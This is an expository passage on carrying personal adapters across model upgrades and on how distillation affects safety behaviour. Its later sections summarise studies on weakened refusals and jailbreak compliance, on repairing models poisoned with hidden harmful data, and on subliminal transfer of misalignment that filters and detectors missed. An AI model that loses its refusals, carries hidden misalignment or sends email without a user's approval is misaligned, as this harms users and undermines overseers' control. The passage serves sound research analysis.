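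Earlier results were much more encouraging. *PortLLM* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated updates by training a base model further on public data, then attached adapters trained on the original model. On each of seven tasks with Mistral-7B, the copied adapter either beat a newly trained one or scored within about 1 point of it. On school maths problems, it scored 41.3%, compared with 35.0% for the new adapter and 15.2% for the updated model without an adapter.

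They also offered a reason. Call the updated model θ′, the old adapter Δ, and the adapter that new training would produce Δ′. Then

θ′ + Δ′ = (θ′ + Δ) + (Δ′ − Δ),

and copying ignores only the last term. In their measurements this term was on average 136 times smaller than the rest, by a standard measure of a table's overall size. This is a weak argument, because the comparison is with the whole model. Any adapter is a small change to its model, and these ones raised accuracy by as much as 26 points. A difference can be tiny next to billions of weights and still matter a great deal next to the adapter.

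The tasks were different too. Khan and colleagues used "personalization" to mean fitting a model to a type of task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For such a task, most of what the adapter adds is the same for every user.

The same approach did worse in *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, and attached the old adapter after each stage. It was always less accurate than on the original model, but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it worked best after the last, and the researchers suggest this is because news resembles the text Llama first learned from. The loss therefore did not simply grow with the amount of further training, so a company can't tell from the size of an update how well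 old adapters will work afterward.

Their own method, ReLoRA, mixes the old adapter with the change in the base model, searches for the best proportions, and then trains the mixture further. In a test on sorting newsgroup posts, changing from equal proportions to 1.9 for the adapter and 0.6 for the base model's change raised accuracy from 35.6% to 77.2%. ReLoRA got adapters ready for use up to 8.9 times faster than other methods. It suits a company that has thousands of task adapters and the data behind them, but a phone that has discarded its user's choices lacks the data for the further training.

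How well an adapter transfers may also depend on the stage of the model's development at which it was trained. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), researchers trained adapters that gave the open model OLMo-3-32B a concern for animal welfare, then attached each one to versions of the model from different stages. Only the adapter trained before the model had learned to follow instructions left the model coherent at every stage. Some of these transfers were to versions older than the adapter, which would not happen in an upgrade. Still, a phone trains its personal adapter on the finished model, so Ruth's adapter would not be the kind that transferred well.

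### Translating the weights

If the old tables don't fit, software may be able to convert them. LoRASuite, a method from 2025, matches the layers and attention heads of the two models and transforms each part of the adapter accordingly. Chen and colleagues tried it on the Phi upgrade. They wrote their own version from the published equations because the released code did not support these models.

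The converted adapter scored 8.9%, far below the 26.3% that the new model scored with no adapter. Training the converted adapter on up to 100 of the user's labelled films raised its score to 26.2%. The same training applied to the vendor's adapter reached 57.7%, so starting from the converted weights was worse than discarding them.

The formula seems to be partly at fault. When the researchers used it to move one user's adapter from Phi-3.5-mini to the same model, which should change nothing, accuracy fell by 25.8 points. The formula multiplies by transposed tables of weights, where inverses would cancel out. With inverses and one other step simplified, the same test changed only one prediction. But the LoRASuite paper's own results, on Llama and Qwen models, were not much better. Before further training, its converted adapters scored within a point of using no adapter.

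Conversion may work better when the adapter is designed for it. *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter to strengthening or weakening features that the base model already has, on the theory that related models share these features. It carried a visual style from one image generator to another without further training, which an ordinary adapter did not. This doesn't help someone who already has an ordinary adapter, and a visual style is very different from how Ruth labels her notes.

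### Retraining from saved choices

If a phone has kept its user's films and the tags she gave them, it can train the vendor's new adapter on them. In the three upgrades, the retrained adapter scored 0.1 to 2.4 points higher than the old personal model, so performance did not drop on average.

These results depend on careful choice of training settings. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by comparing many on validation data. When they instead reused the settings that had produced the old adapter, accuracy ended 2.3 to 5.1 points below the old model's. Even with identical settings, two runs on the Qwen upgrades differed by 2.4 to 3.0 points on average for a single user and test set, so a small gain or loss for one person is little evidence of a real change.

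The main objection to retraining is that the phone must keep a record of everything the user chose, in case of another upgrade. An app would store films or articles anyway, but it may have no other reason to store what the user thought of them.

### Distilling the old personal model

Even if the choices are gone, the old base with its adapter attached still behaves as the user taught it to. Heirloom therefore uses that model as the teacher and distils it into a new adapter, in two phases:

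1. The old personal model answers a set of prompts. For film tagging, the phone records a probability for each of the 15 tags. It then unloads the old model.
2. The phone loads the new base with the vendor's adapter, and trains that adapter to give the same probabilities. It then deletes the recorded answers.

The phases are separate because a phone may not have enough memory for both models at once. During training on the test phone, the larger of the two new Qwen models left 2.2 GB of memory free, but the old model needed 3.9 GB. The recorded answers for 128 films take up only about 3.8 KB.

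The two models split words into tokens differently, so Heirloom compares their probabilities for whole tags. For a prompt *x* and a tag ℓ, the teacher's probability is

*p*<sub>T</sub>(ℓ | *x*) = exp *z*<sub>T</sub>(*x*, ℓ) / Σ<sub>ℓ′</sub> exp *z*<sub>T</sub>(*x*, ℓ′),

where *z*<sub>T</sub>(*x*, ℓ) is the score that the teacher gives to the first token of the tag, and the sum runs over all 15 tags. If "dark comedy" scores 3.0, "violence" 2.5 and everything else far less, the probabilities are about 62% and 38%. The new model computes its own probabilities, *p*<sub>S</sub>, in the same way with its own tokens. If two tags start with the same token, Heirloom uses the first position at which they differ. Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>S</sub>, averaged over the prompts.

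The best source of prompts is the user's own past inputs, such as descriptions of films she tagged, without the tags. The researchers kept at most 128 of these. If none are stored on the phone, the vendor can supply 512 public film descriptions, or the new model can write 512 of its own.

Without the user's tags, the phone can't use accuracy to decide when to stop training. It can instead set aside a fifth of the prompts and measure how closely the new model matches the teacher on those. For film tagging with stored inputs, training for a fixed eight passes through the prompts worked about as well.

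### What survived on film tagging

The table shows the change in accuracy from the old personal model, in percentage points. The brackets give the negative flip rate.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B → 3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B → 3.5-4B | Phi-3.5 → Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's adapter only | −15.4 (47%) | −12.1 (38%) | −13.7 (38%) |
| Vendor's adapter, with eight labelled examples in the prompt | −15.0 (46%) | −9.1 (32%) | −6.2 (27%) |
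| Retraining from labels | +2.4 (21%) | +2.3 (15%) | +0.1 (17%) |
| Distilling, stored inputs | +1.9 (14%) | +0.6 (15%) | −0.3 (13%) |
| Distilling, public prompts | −0.5 (14%) | −0.9 (13%) | −1.9 (13%) |
| Distilling, self-written prompts | −1.3 (16%) | −2.2 (15%) | −2.1 (15%) |
| Distilling a teacher without the personal adapter | −10.6 (37%) | −15.0 (40%) | −14.1 (37%) |

Distillation with stored inputs kept average accuracy within 2 points of the old model's in all three upgrades and in the refresh. In the refresh, distillation lost 0.8 points and copying lost 7.2. Even there, starting distillation from the copied adapter instead of the vendor's made the result 5.1 points worse.

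The last row is a control. The researchers used the same films and training, but the teacher was the old base with only the vendor's adapter. Almost all the benefit disappeared. The new model therefore gained from what the old one had learned about the user, not from the extra training.

The new model ended 1.8 to 3.3 points lower when it learned only the teacher's top tag for each film instead of the teacher's probabilities. Chen and colleagues took this simpler approach from UpgradeBench, a benchmark that Chen and Zhang published in August 2026. According to Chen and colleagues, UpgradeBench showed that across successive generations of Qwen models, having the old model relabel saved inputs can come close to retraining with the correct labels.

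Trans-LoRA had moved adapters by distillation in 2024. It generates artificial examples of a task, keeps those that look most like real ones, and has the old model answer them. Adding a version of this filter to Heirloom changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 points. The rest of Trans-LoRA was not tested.

With these small models, placing the user's labelled examples in the prompt did much worse than moving the adapter. This result may not count against storing preferences as text for larger models. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work on the same benchmark found that, with larger models, retrieved examples can beat an adapter trained for each user.

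### Why imitation keeps the mistakes

Average accuracy hardly changed, but the negative flip rate was 13% to 15%, which is far from zero. In the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B, the old model tagged about 54 films in 100 correctly. After distillation, the new model got roughly 8 of those wrong and correctly tagged about 9 or 10 that the old model had missed. Retraining led to nearly the same number of correct tags but more changes in both directions, with roughly 11 losses and 14 gains.

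The difference comes from the training targets. Retraining uses the tags the user chose, so it can correct a case that the old model got wrong. Distillation uses the old model's answers. For films in the old adapter's training data, those answers often match the user's tags, because the adapter learned them. For any other film they are guesses, and the new model learns the wrong guesses along with the right ones.

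A user who is used to her assistant may like this because fewer things change at once. But if Ruth's old adapter encodes her preferences incorrectly, or reflects a habit she has since dropped, distillation will pass that on, and the negative flip rate will not reveal it. Retraining on her recent choices would then be better, provided the phone has them.

### Longer histories and free text

Film tagging suited the method because 128 stored inputs covered the entire training history of 16 of the 19 users. Chen and colleagues also tested predicting product ratings, from one to five stars, for 100 users, each with 450 reviews to train on. In the upgrade to Qwen3.5-4B, distilling from 128 reviews left accuracy 0.9 points below the old model's, and 67 of the 100 users were worse off than before. Distilling from all 450 reviews brought accuracy to 0.7 points above the old model's, and retraining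 from all the labels brought it to 1.3 points above.

Prompts that the new model wrote itself worked badly here, lowering performance by 4.8 points for the 20 users the researchers tested them on. A model can apparently invent a usable film description more easily than a review that shows how a particular person assigns star ratings.

Free text has no fixed list of answers to compare, so the old model writes its answer and the new one learns to reproduce it. The researchers tested this on headlines, with ten users who had 510 to 1,000 articles each. They scored each generated headline from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared, in the same order, with the user's own headline.

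| Method | Qwen3-1.7B → 3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B → 3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| Vendor's adapter only | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Distilling from up to 512 articles | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| Retraining from all labels | 13.1 | 14.6 |

Distillation recovered most of the personal style in one upgrade and all of it in the other, but retraining did better for nine of the ten users in each. All the scores are low and close together, partly because two good headlines for the same article may share few words. They are weak evidence of whether a user would recognise the style as her own.

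These tests also don't account for time. The film data has no usable dates, so the researchers split the films at random, and each test covers only one upgrade. Errors might build up over several phone software upgrades, as they do when a model writes each summary from the previous one.

### Time, battery and privacy

On a OnePlus 15 phone, moving a typical user's film adapter to Qwen3.5-4B took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery. Retraining from labels took about 10 minutes and 5%, because it needed fewer passes over the data. Either could finish overnight while the phone charges. The phone had a clip-on fan, but training took only 9% longer without it.

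Without any history, the same upgrade used 512 public or self-written prompts and took over two hours and an estimated 60% to 69% of a full battery charge, even with training cut short in a way that lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 more points. Letting the phone search for the best training length with public prompts would have taken nearly 15 hours. The accuracy figures all come from adapters trained on larger computers. In a comparison, the outputs of adapters trained on phones matched those of the larger-computer versions for 891 of 919 films.

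Heirloom sends nothing about the user off the phone, and it lets the phone delete the tags she chose once the old adapter has learned from them. The app's records would then show films without tags, but the adapter still holds information about those tags. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular record was in an adapter's training data. Heirloom also relies on the old model reproducing many of the user's own tags when it is given the same films again, so anyone who had the old model and the stored films could recover many of the deleted tags in the same way.

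The inputs may be more private than the choices. A film description is harmless, but if the phone has learned which of Ruth's messages are urgent, the stored inputs are her messages. If she asks the phone to forget a year of notes, it would also have to discard the adapter trained on them and any adapter it later distilled from that one.

### Preferences learned by reinforcement

In all these experiments, the adapter learned from examples with a known answer. A model can also learn by reinforcement, where it tries different answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. According to gu-log's blog post *Can Your Model Preferences Be 'Inherited'?* (2026), Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face asked on X in March 2026 whether preferences taught this way could move to the next base model. In the post's paraphrase, Wolf thought some researchers had worked on parts of the problem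 but hardly anyone was working on the whole.

A company that trained a model on labelled examples can save them and train the next model on them. Reinforcement learning leaves less to reuse, because the record consists of the old model's attempts and the rewards they earned, and a new model may never make the same attempts. The company can run the training again if the rewards came from a program, but if they came from Ruth's reactions over a year, it would have to ask her to react again.

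Distillation may offer a way round this, because it needs only the old model's outputs, however that model learned to produce them. But an agent that has learned when to ask Ruth a question and when to carry on makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what it faces next. Chen and colleagues' results don't show that such behaviour would survive, because each of their tasks called for one short answer.

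Another question in the blog post is how much of a customisation expresses the user's wishes and how much only corrected the old model's faults. If Ruth's adapter shortened a wordy model's answers and the successor is already terse, that correction doesn't need to be transferred. Distilling it would do no harm if the student matches the length of the old answers, but copying it could make the answers too short, because it would shorten answers that are already brief.

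### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on what data the phone still has when the upgrade arrives. If it has both inputs and labels, retraining takes less compute than distillation and is usually a little more accurate, though it may change more of what the user is used to. If it has only inputs, distillation is the best of the methods tested. If it has neither, distilling from public prompts still works much better than using the vendor's adapter. Copying the old adapter takes seconds and needs no data, so if it loads on the new model, the phone could use it until it next charges.

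Distillation requires the old base model. If the manufacturer overwrites it during the update, the teacher is lost, and if the phone has also deleted the labels, it can no longer recover the habit. The update should therefore keep the old base at least until the phone has recorded the teacher's answers, and preferably until the new adapter has passed a test. A user can't arrange that herself. She also can't do any of this with an assistant that runs on a company's servers, because only the company has access to the weights.

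### Why a prohibition should stay in text

None of these studies tested a prohibition. The tasks involved tags, ratings, headlines and standard benchmark questions, where a wrong answer makes the result worse but breaks no rule. Losing 13% of the cases that the old model handled correctly may be tolerable for a preference, but not for Ruth's email rule.

The loss that Heirloom minimises is also poorly suited to preventing rare, serious errors. Suppose the old model had a 0.1% chance of sending an unapproved email in some situation, and the new one has a 5% chance. The divergence between them is about 0.046. If the old model was split 60 to 40 between two film tags and the new one is split 45 to 55, the divergence is about 0.045. Training therefore penalises a fiftyfold rise in the risk of breaking a rule about as much as a mild change of taste. An adapter meant to preserve a prohibition would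 need training that gives those cases much more weight.

An adapter is therefore a reasonable place to store Ruth's way of labelling notes, but a bad place for her email rule. Even if the rule is in her instructions, she should test it again after a new adapter is installed, because an adapter changes how the model responds to everything in its context, including the rule.

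## Keeping safety behaviour when a model is distilled

A company that distils a large model into a cheaper one usually cares most about ordinary work, so it trains the student on ordinary questions and the teacher's answers. A well-behaved teacher would refuse to help forge a prescription, but ordinary questions give it no reason to refuse, so the student's training data may contain no refusals. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models check whether the student learned the teacher's skills, but not whether it learned the teacher's safety behaviour.

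### What imitation leaves open

Distillation makes the student match the teacher on a chosen set of inputs, *D*. If the student learns from probabilities, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities, *p*<sub>T</sub>, and the student's, *p*<sub>S</sub>, averaged over *D*. A request outside *D* adds nothing to this average, so the student can match the teacher perfectly on *D* and still answer a request that the teacher would refuse. How it responds depends on what it did before and on how the training changed it. (A student can also acquire some traits from unrelated data, as the next section explains.)

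Developers often start with a small model, the student, that already refuses harmful requests. Distillation can weaken these refusals because the same weights handle every request. Training that makes the student more forthcoming about musical instruments may also make it more forthcoming about explosives.

### Distilling on harmless tasks

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues measured this damage in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (September 2026). They used three pairs of open models, all of which had been through safety training. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion weights and the students 2 to 3 billion. They trained the students on about 11,400 everyday instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. The loss gave equal weight to matching a reference answer and matching the teacher's probabilities.

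They trained each student in two formats. One was the model's chat template, which puts special markers around each message to show who is speaking. The other was plain text with the headings "Instruction" and "Response". They then tested every student with the chat template, as a product would normally use it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the student complied with:

| Student | Test | Before | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
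|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

Students distilled with the chat template lost more of their refusals than plain-text students in every row of the table, but they also learned more. Gemma's average score for following instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat template and only to 23.6 with plain text. The plain-text students might have kept their refusals because they had learned less. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because the plain-text Llama student complied with harmful requests on HarmBench more often than a more skilled Llama trained without a teacher. But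 that comparison relies on the student's 29.8% compliance rate in the table, and two other versions of the distillation loss gave about 12.5% for the same student and format.

In two of the three model families, the teacher was not the main cause of the loss of safety behaviour. Gemma and Qwen students trained only on the reference answers, in the chat template, complied with 53.2% and 41.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than the distilled students. For Llama, however, adding the teacher raised compliance on HarmBench from 22.5% to 39.8%.

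Budathoki and colleagues also tested the Llama and Gemma pairs with the teacher and student in different formats. Harmful compliance stayed within 2.3 points of its original level, whether the teacher or the student had the chat template. They conclude that the student's template matters most, but their figures suggest that a match between the two formats matters more. They do not report how much the students learned in these tests, so the mismatch may have protected refusals by making the training less effective.

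The damage was also visible inside the models. For each layer, the researchers calculated the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. After plain-text training, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original, where 1 means they point the same way. After chat-template training, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75. The researchers suggest that models learn to associate the chat markers with refusing, and that training on thousands of harmless answers in the same format weakens the association.

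One proposed safeguard is to train in plain text and deploy with the chat template, but this protection depends on the format in use. In tests of the Qwen students without chat markers, the plain-text student complied with 57.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 54.1% for the chat-template student and 44.9% for the original model.

### A medical student less safe than its teacher

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found a larger loss of safety behaviour when the teacher was a specialist model. They trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, to ordinary medical questions. They tested the trained Llama, the untuned Llama and Meditron-7B on 50 harmful prompts they had written and 5,000 that a model had generated. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

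| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 written prompts | Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 33 | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 23 | 47.7% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 43 | 65.3% |

The gap between student and teacher is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the test had only fifty prompts. The two received different verdicts on ten prompts, and the totals imply that the student's answer was the unsafe one on all ten.

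The teacher, Meditron, gave unsafe answers to 66% of the written prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether a reliably cautious teacher's refusals would carry over to the student. The scoring is also in doubt, because Jahan and Sun report that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the same prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 66% figure.

They conclude that medical skill transfers while safety does not, but their evidence that skill transfers is weak. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers to harmless questions were less like the teacher's than the untuned model's were (0.42 against 0.50). On another, the student's answers were slightly closer (0.35 against 0.32). There is firmer evidence that training on harmless medical answers made Llama less cautious. A version trained on only 1,000 questions from one of the medical datasets still gave 34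 unsafe answers out of 50.

### Adding refusals to the training data

Adding harmful requests and the teacher's refusals to *D*, the obvious remedy, can make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to teach students to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, in several languages. The students became less safe, although the teacher had complied only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that distillation can amplify a teacher's small weaknesses.

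Another approach teaches the student the reasons for a refusal. A teacher receives a request together with written safety policies, reasons about which apply, and answers. After a filter removes bad examples, the student trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, without the policies. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this in April 2026 with seven teachers and six students. These are some of their results on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 test prompts, as the share of harmful answers:

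| Student | Before | 8B Llama teacher | 70B Llama teacher | QwQ-32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.1% | 11.6% | 13.7% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7% | 11.0% | 47.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.8% | 25.0% | 28.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 35.4% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 54.2% |

The same kind of training made some students much safer and others much less safe. Larger teachers generally gave safer answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. The 70B teacher more than doubled the Llama student's rate of harmful answers, while the 8B teacher nearly halved it. A company therefore cannot assume that a teacher with a good safety score will produce a safe student. Choosing the smallest teacher does not solve this, because students of the weakest teachers lost more of their general ability.

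Pathmanathan and Huang traced many of the unsafe answers to the student's original model. When a student answered unsafely, its internal state was closer to what the original model's would have been. But when they drew eight answers to each request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced mostly safe ones. Picking the answer whose internal state was least like the original model's cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak by an average of 31%, but it also lowered scores by about 8% in maths and 11% in general knowledge.

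### Controlling what the student copies

Two methods from the summer of 2026 give the developer more control over what the student copies. In the first, *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the student model itself, altered to refuse more often. *SafeSteer* computes the model's refusal direction, *d*, and adds it to the internal state *h* at one layer, so that later layers receive *h* + *d*. The resulting teacher refuses almost everything, including the question "Who is Larry Page?"

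Copying this teacher in full would make the student useless. SafeSteer therefore picks out the 50 tokens whose probability the added direction most consistently raises. Some are words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and others give a reason, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The student then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests. At each position in an answer, training minimises

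Σ<sub>*v*∈*S*</sub> *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) log [*p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*)],

where *S* is the set of 50 tokens. The loss ignores the teacher's probabilities for all other tokens, which leaves most of the student's language alone.

The table gives results before and after this training. Harmful compliance is the average over seven tests, general ability is the average score on five, and needless refusals are the share of 805 harmless instructions that the model refused.

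| Model | Harmful compliance | General ability | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

The Qwen models became clearly safer, but their needless refusals nearly doubled, with one model refusing 14 more of the 805 instructions and the other 11 more. The Llama models changed little in safety or needless refusals. The refusal counts are rough because software searched the answers for phrases such as "not recommended", which can also appear in helpful answers. The instructions were also ordinary, so the test is weak evidence of how the models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

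The ability scores come from runs in which the models always chose the most probable token. With more random output, Llama 3.2 3B's score fell from 60.1 to 55.6. The results also depend on how the token list is made. When Li and colleagues picked the tokens from the ordinary model's answers instead of the teacher's, the list filled with line breaks, and Llama 3 8B's compliance on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

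SafeSteer strengthens refusals that a model can already produce, so it might restore refusals that distillation has weakened in a student model. It does not transfer behaviour from a different teacher.

Routed distillation does use a second model. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, consider a model that gained a skill from further training but lost its refusals because someone had hidden harmful examples in the data. The original model still refuses, and the retrained one has the skill. The student starts as a copy of the retrained model and learns from both. For each position *t* in an example, the target *q*<sub>t</sub> is

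- the original model's probabilities, if the request is harmful
- the retrained model's probabilities, if the request is an ordinary task.

Training brings the student's probabilities, *p*<sub>t</sub>, closer to this target by minimising

Σ<sub>*v*∈*K*</sub> *q*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) log [*q*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*)] + *q̄*<sub>t</sub> log (*q̄*<sub>t</sub> / *p̄*<sub>t</sub>).

Here *K* contains the teacher's most probable tokens, and *q̄*<sub>t</sub> and *p̄*<sub>t</sub> are the total probabilities that the teacher and student give to all other tokens.

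Guo and colleagues tested this on three models that had learned to write database queries. Before the repair, the models complied with 60% to 65% of harmful requests. After a repair in their usual chat format, the rate in that format was about 2% for Llama 2, 5% for Gemma 2 and 7% to 11% for Qwen 2.5, and the models wrote queries about as well as before. 250 harmful requests and 1,250 ordinary tasks were enough to repair Llama 2. In a separate test, removing the second teacher lowered the share of correct queries from 60.7% to 56.3%.

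The repaired Llama 2 complied with 2.4% of harmful requests in its chat format but 19.7% in a bare format without the usual markers. Guo and colleagues treat this as evidence that a repair can fail when someone changes the prompt. But the original model, which served as the teacher, complied with 18.6% in the bare format, so the repair had restored nearly all of its safety behaviour. Testing only in the chat format would still have made the repaired model look much safer than it was.

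Guo and colleagues do not report how often a student model refuses harmless requests. The query scores rule out frequent refusals of database work, but a student could still have become too cautious about other subjects.

### What this means for a user's own rules

None of these experiments included a rule set by one user, so applying their results to Ruth's email rule is an inference. If her assistant's company replaces its model with a distilled one, her rule normally stays in her instructions, and the student receives it as text. The student may then follow such text less reliably than the teacher did.

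The student can learn Ruth's rule only if the rule affected the training data. For that, the teacher would need to have the rule in its context, receive a request the rule applies to, and hold the email until she approves. A summary of a letter would look the same with or without her rule, so thousands of summaries would teach the student nothing about it.

Training a student model on even a year of Ruth's real conversations might teach it the wrong behaviour. A company that trains only on completed tasks would discard the cases where the assistant stopped and waited for her, and keep those where it sent the email. If her approval is missing from those records, the student would be trained on examples that appear to show the assistant sending email without approval.

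Routed distillation may offer a better way to build the data. A company could send requests covered by a user's rule to a teacher that has the rule in its context, and all other requests to the usual teacher. The data would also need examples where the user had already approved the email, and examples from users with no such rule. Otherwise the student might ask everyone for permission, which is another form of needless refusal.

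The company should check that the teacher follows the rule, because a prompt may not be enough. Li and colleagues also tried a teacher that had only a safety instruction in its prompt. With it, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 4.5% of harmful requests, compared with 4.6% without it. Supplying the text of one person's rule again is much simpler than training a model to follow it.

A general safety test will not reveal that a student has lost Ruth's rule, because an email to a funder is harmless for most users. Strengthening general refusals, as SafeSteer does by making words such as "illegal" more likely, would not restore the rule either, because Ruth wants the assistant to write the email, save it as a draft and ask her. The tester should run her email probes on the student itself, with her rule in the context and in every format the product uses.

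## Traits that pass through distillation unintentionally

Distillation can copy behaviour that nobody meant to copy, as well as lose behaviour that a developer wanted to keep. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed the same preference. They named this effect subliminal learning, meaning that a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that does not mention the trait.

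If personal preferences behave the same way, a successor trained on the output of Ruth's old assistant might keep some of her preferences without any record of them. Other people's assistants might also pick them up if the company trains a shared model on that output.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers instructed a model to love owls. This model was the teacher.
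2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, with answers such as "(285, 574, 384, …)".
3. Software threw out every answer that broke a strict format, so that no words remained.
4. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the owl instruction, and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

The Particle.news summary *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that the students named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without this training. Cloud and colleagues compared the students with the original model and with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction. The second comparison matters because training on numbers might itself change a model's favourite animal. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees.

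Code and written-out reasoning can also carry traits. In one experiment, a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, solved maths problems step by step. The researchers kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

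The filters might have missed some hint of the trait, so the researchers read many examples themselves and asked language models to identify the trait, with and without labelled examples to learn from. Neither method reliably detected it.

The lists also had little effect on other models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026) therefore limits its claim to models with the same or "behaviourally matched" bases.

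### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The proof is easiest to follow when training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs.

The student starts with the original model's weights, θ<sub>0</sub>. The teacher's weights are θ<sub>0</sub> + εΔ, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher the trait and ε is a small number.

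1. For any input *x*, let *J* be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Because ε is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ε*J*Δ.
2. Training moves the student's weights in the direction that shrinks this difference fastest. With a learning rate η, the step is ηε*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, where *J*<sup>T</sup> is *J* with its rows and columns swapped.
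3. The dot product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher. It is ηε Δ<sup>T</sup>*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ, which equals ηε‖*J*Δ‖².
4. A squared length cannot be negative. The step therefore points at least partly towards the teacher, unless *J*Δ is zero, in which case it has no component in that direction.

This does not depend on the subject of *x*. If the teacher's preference for owls slightly changes how it continues a list of numbers, training the student to copy those numbers moves the student's weights towards ones that produce the same preference.

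The theorem covers one very small training step, whereas real training takes many larger ones, and it doesn't determine how strongly the student will prefer owls. It also requires the student and teacher to start with the same weights. Otherwise, the student's output differs from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, and its *J* is different, so the squared length in step 3 no longer appears. The theorem then doesn't apply, but this doesn't rule out transfer between different models.

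Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher produced one score for each of the ten digits and three extra scores with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to copy the extra scores on images that were not digits learned to recognise digits. In a similar test in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reported that the student's accuracy was over 50%, compared with 10% for guessing.

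### Which traits pass

Blank and colleagues offered an explanation for language models in June 2026. A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to a model's internal state to change its behaviour, as SafeSteer does with the refusal direction. They calculated one for each trait by averaging, over many prompts,

*h*(trait instruction + prompt) − *h*(neutral instruction + prompt),

where *h* is the internal state. Their proposal is that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like adding this vector, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns to add a similar one.

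Students hardly acquired the preference for cats when the vector was removed from their cat-loving teacher while it wrote its numbers, but they did acquire it when the vector was added to a teacher that had no instruction about cats. Removing the learned vector from a trained student eliminated more than half of its preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all.

The account predicts that a trait will pass only if its vector can produce the trait when added directly. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, how well a vector produced a preference was strongly correlated with how well that preference passed (0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't produce the preferences, and those preferences did not pass. The vector for peacocks worked well, but students acquired that preference only after training on the data ten times instead of twice.

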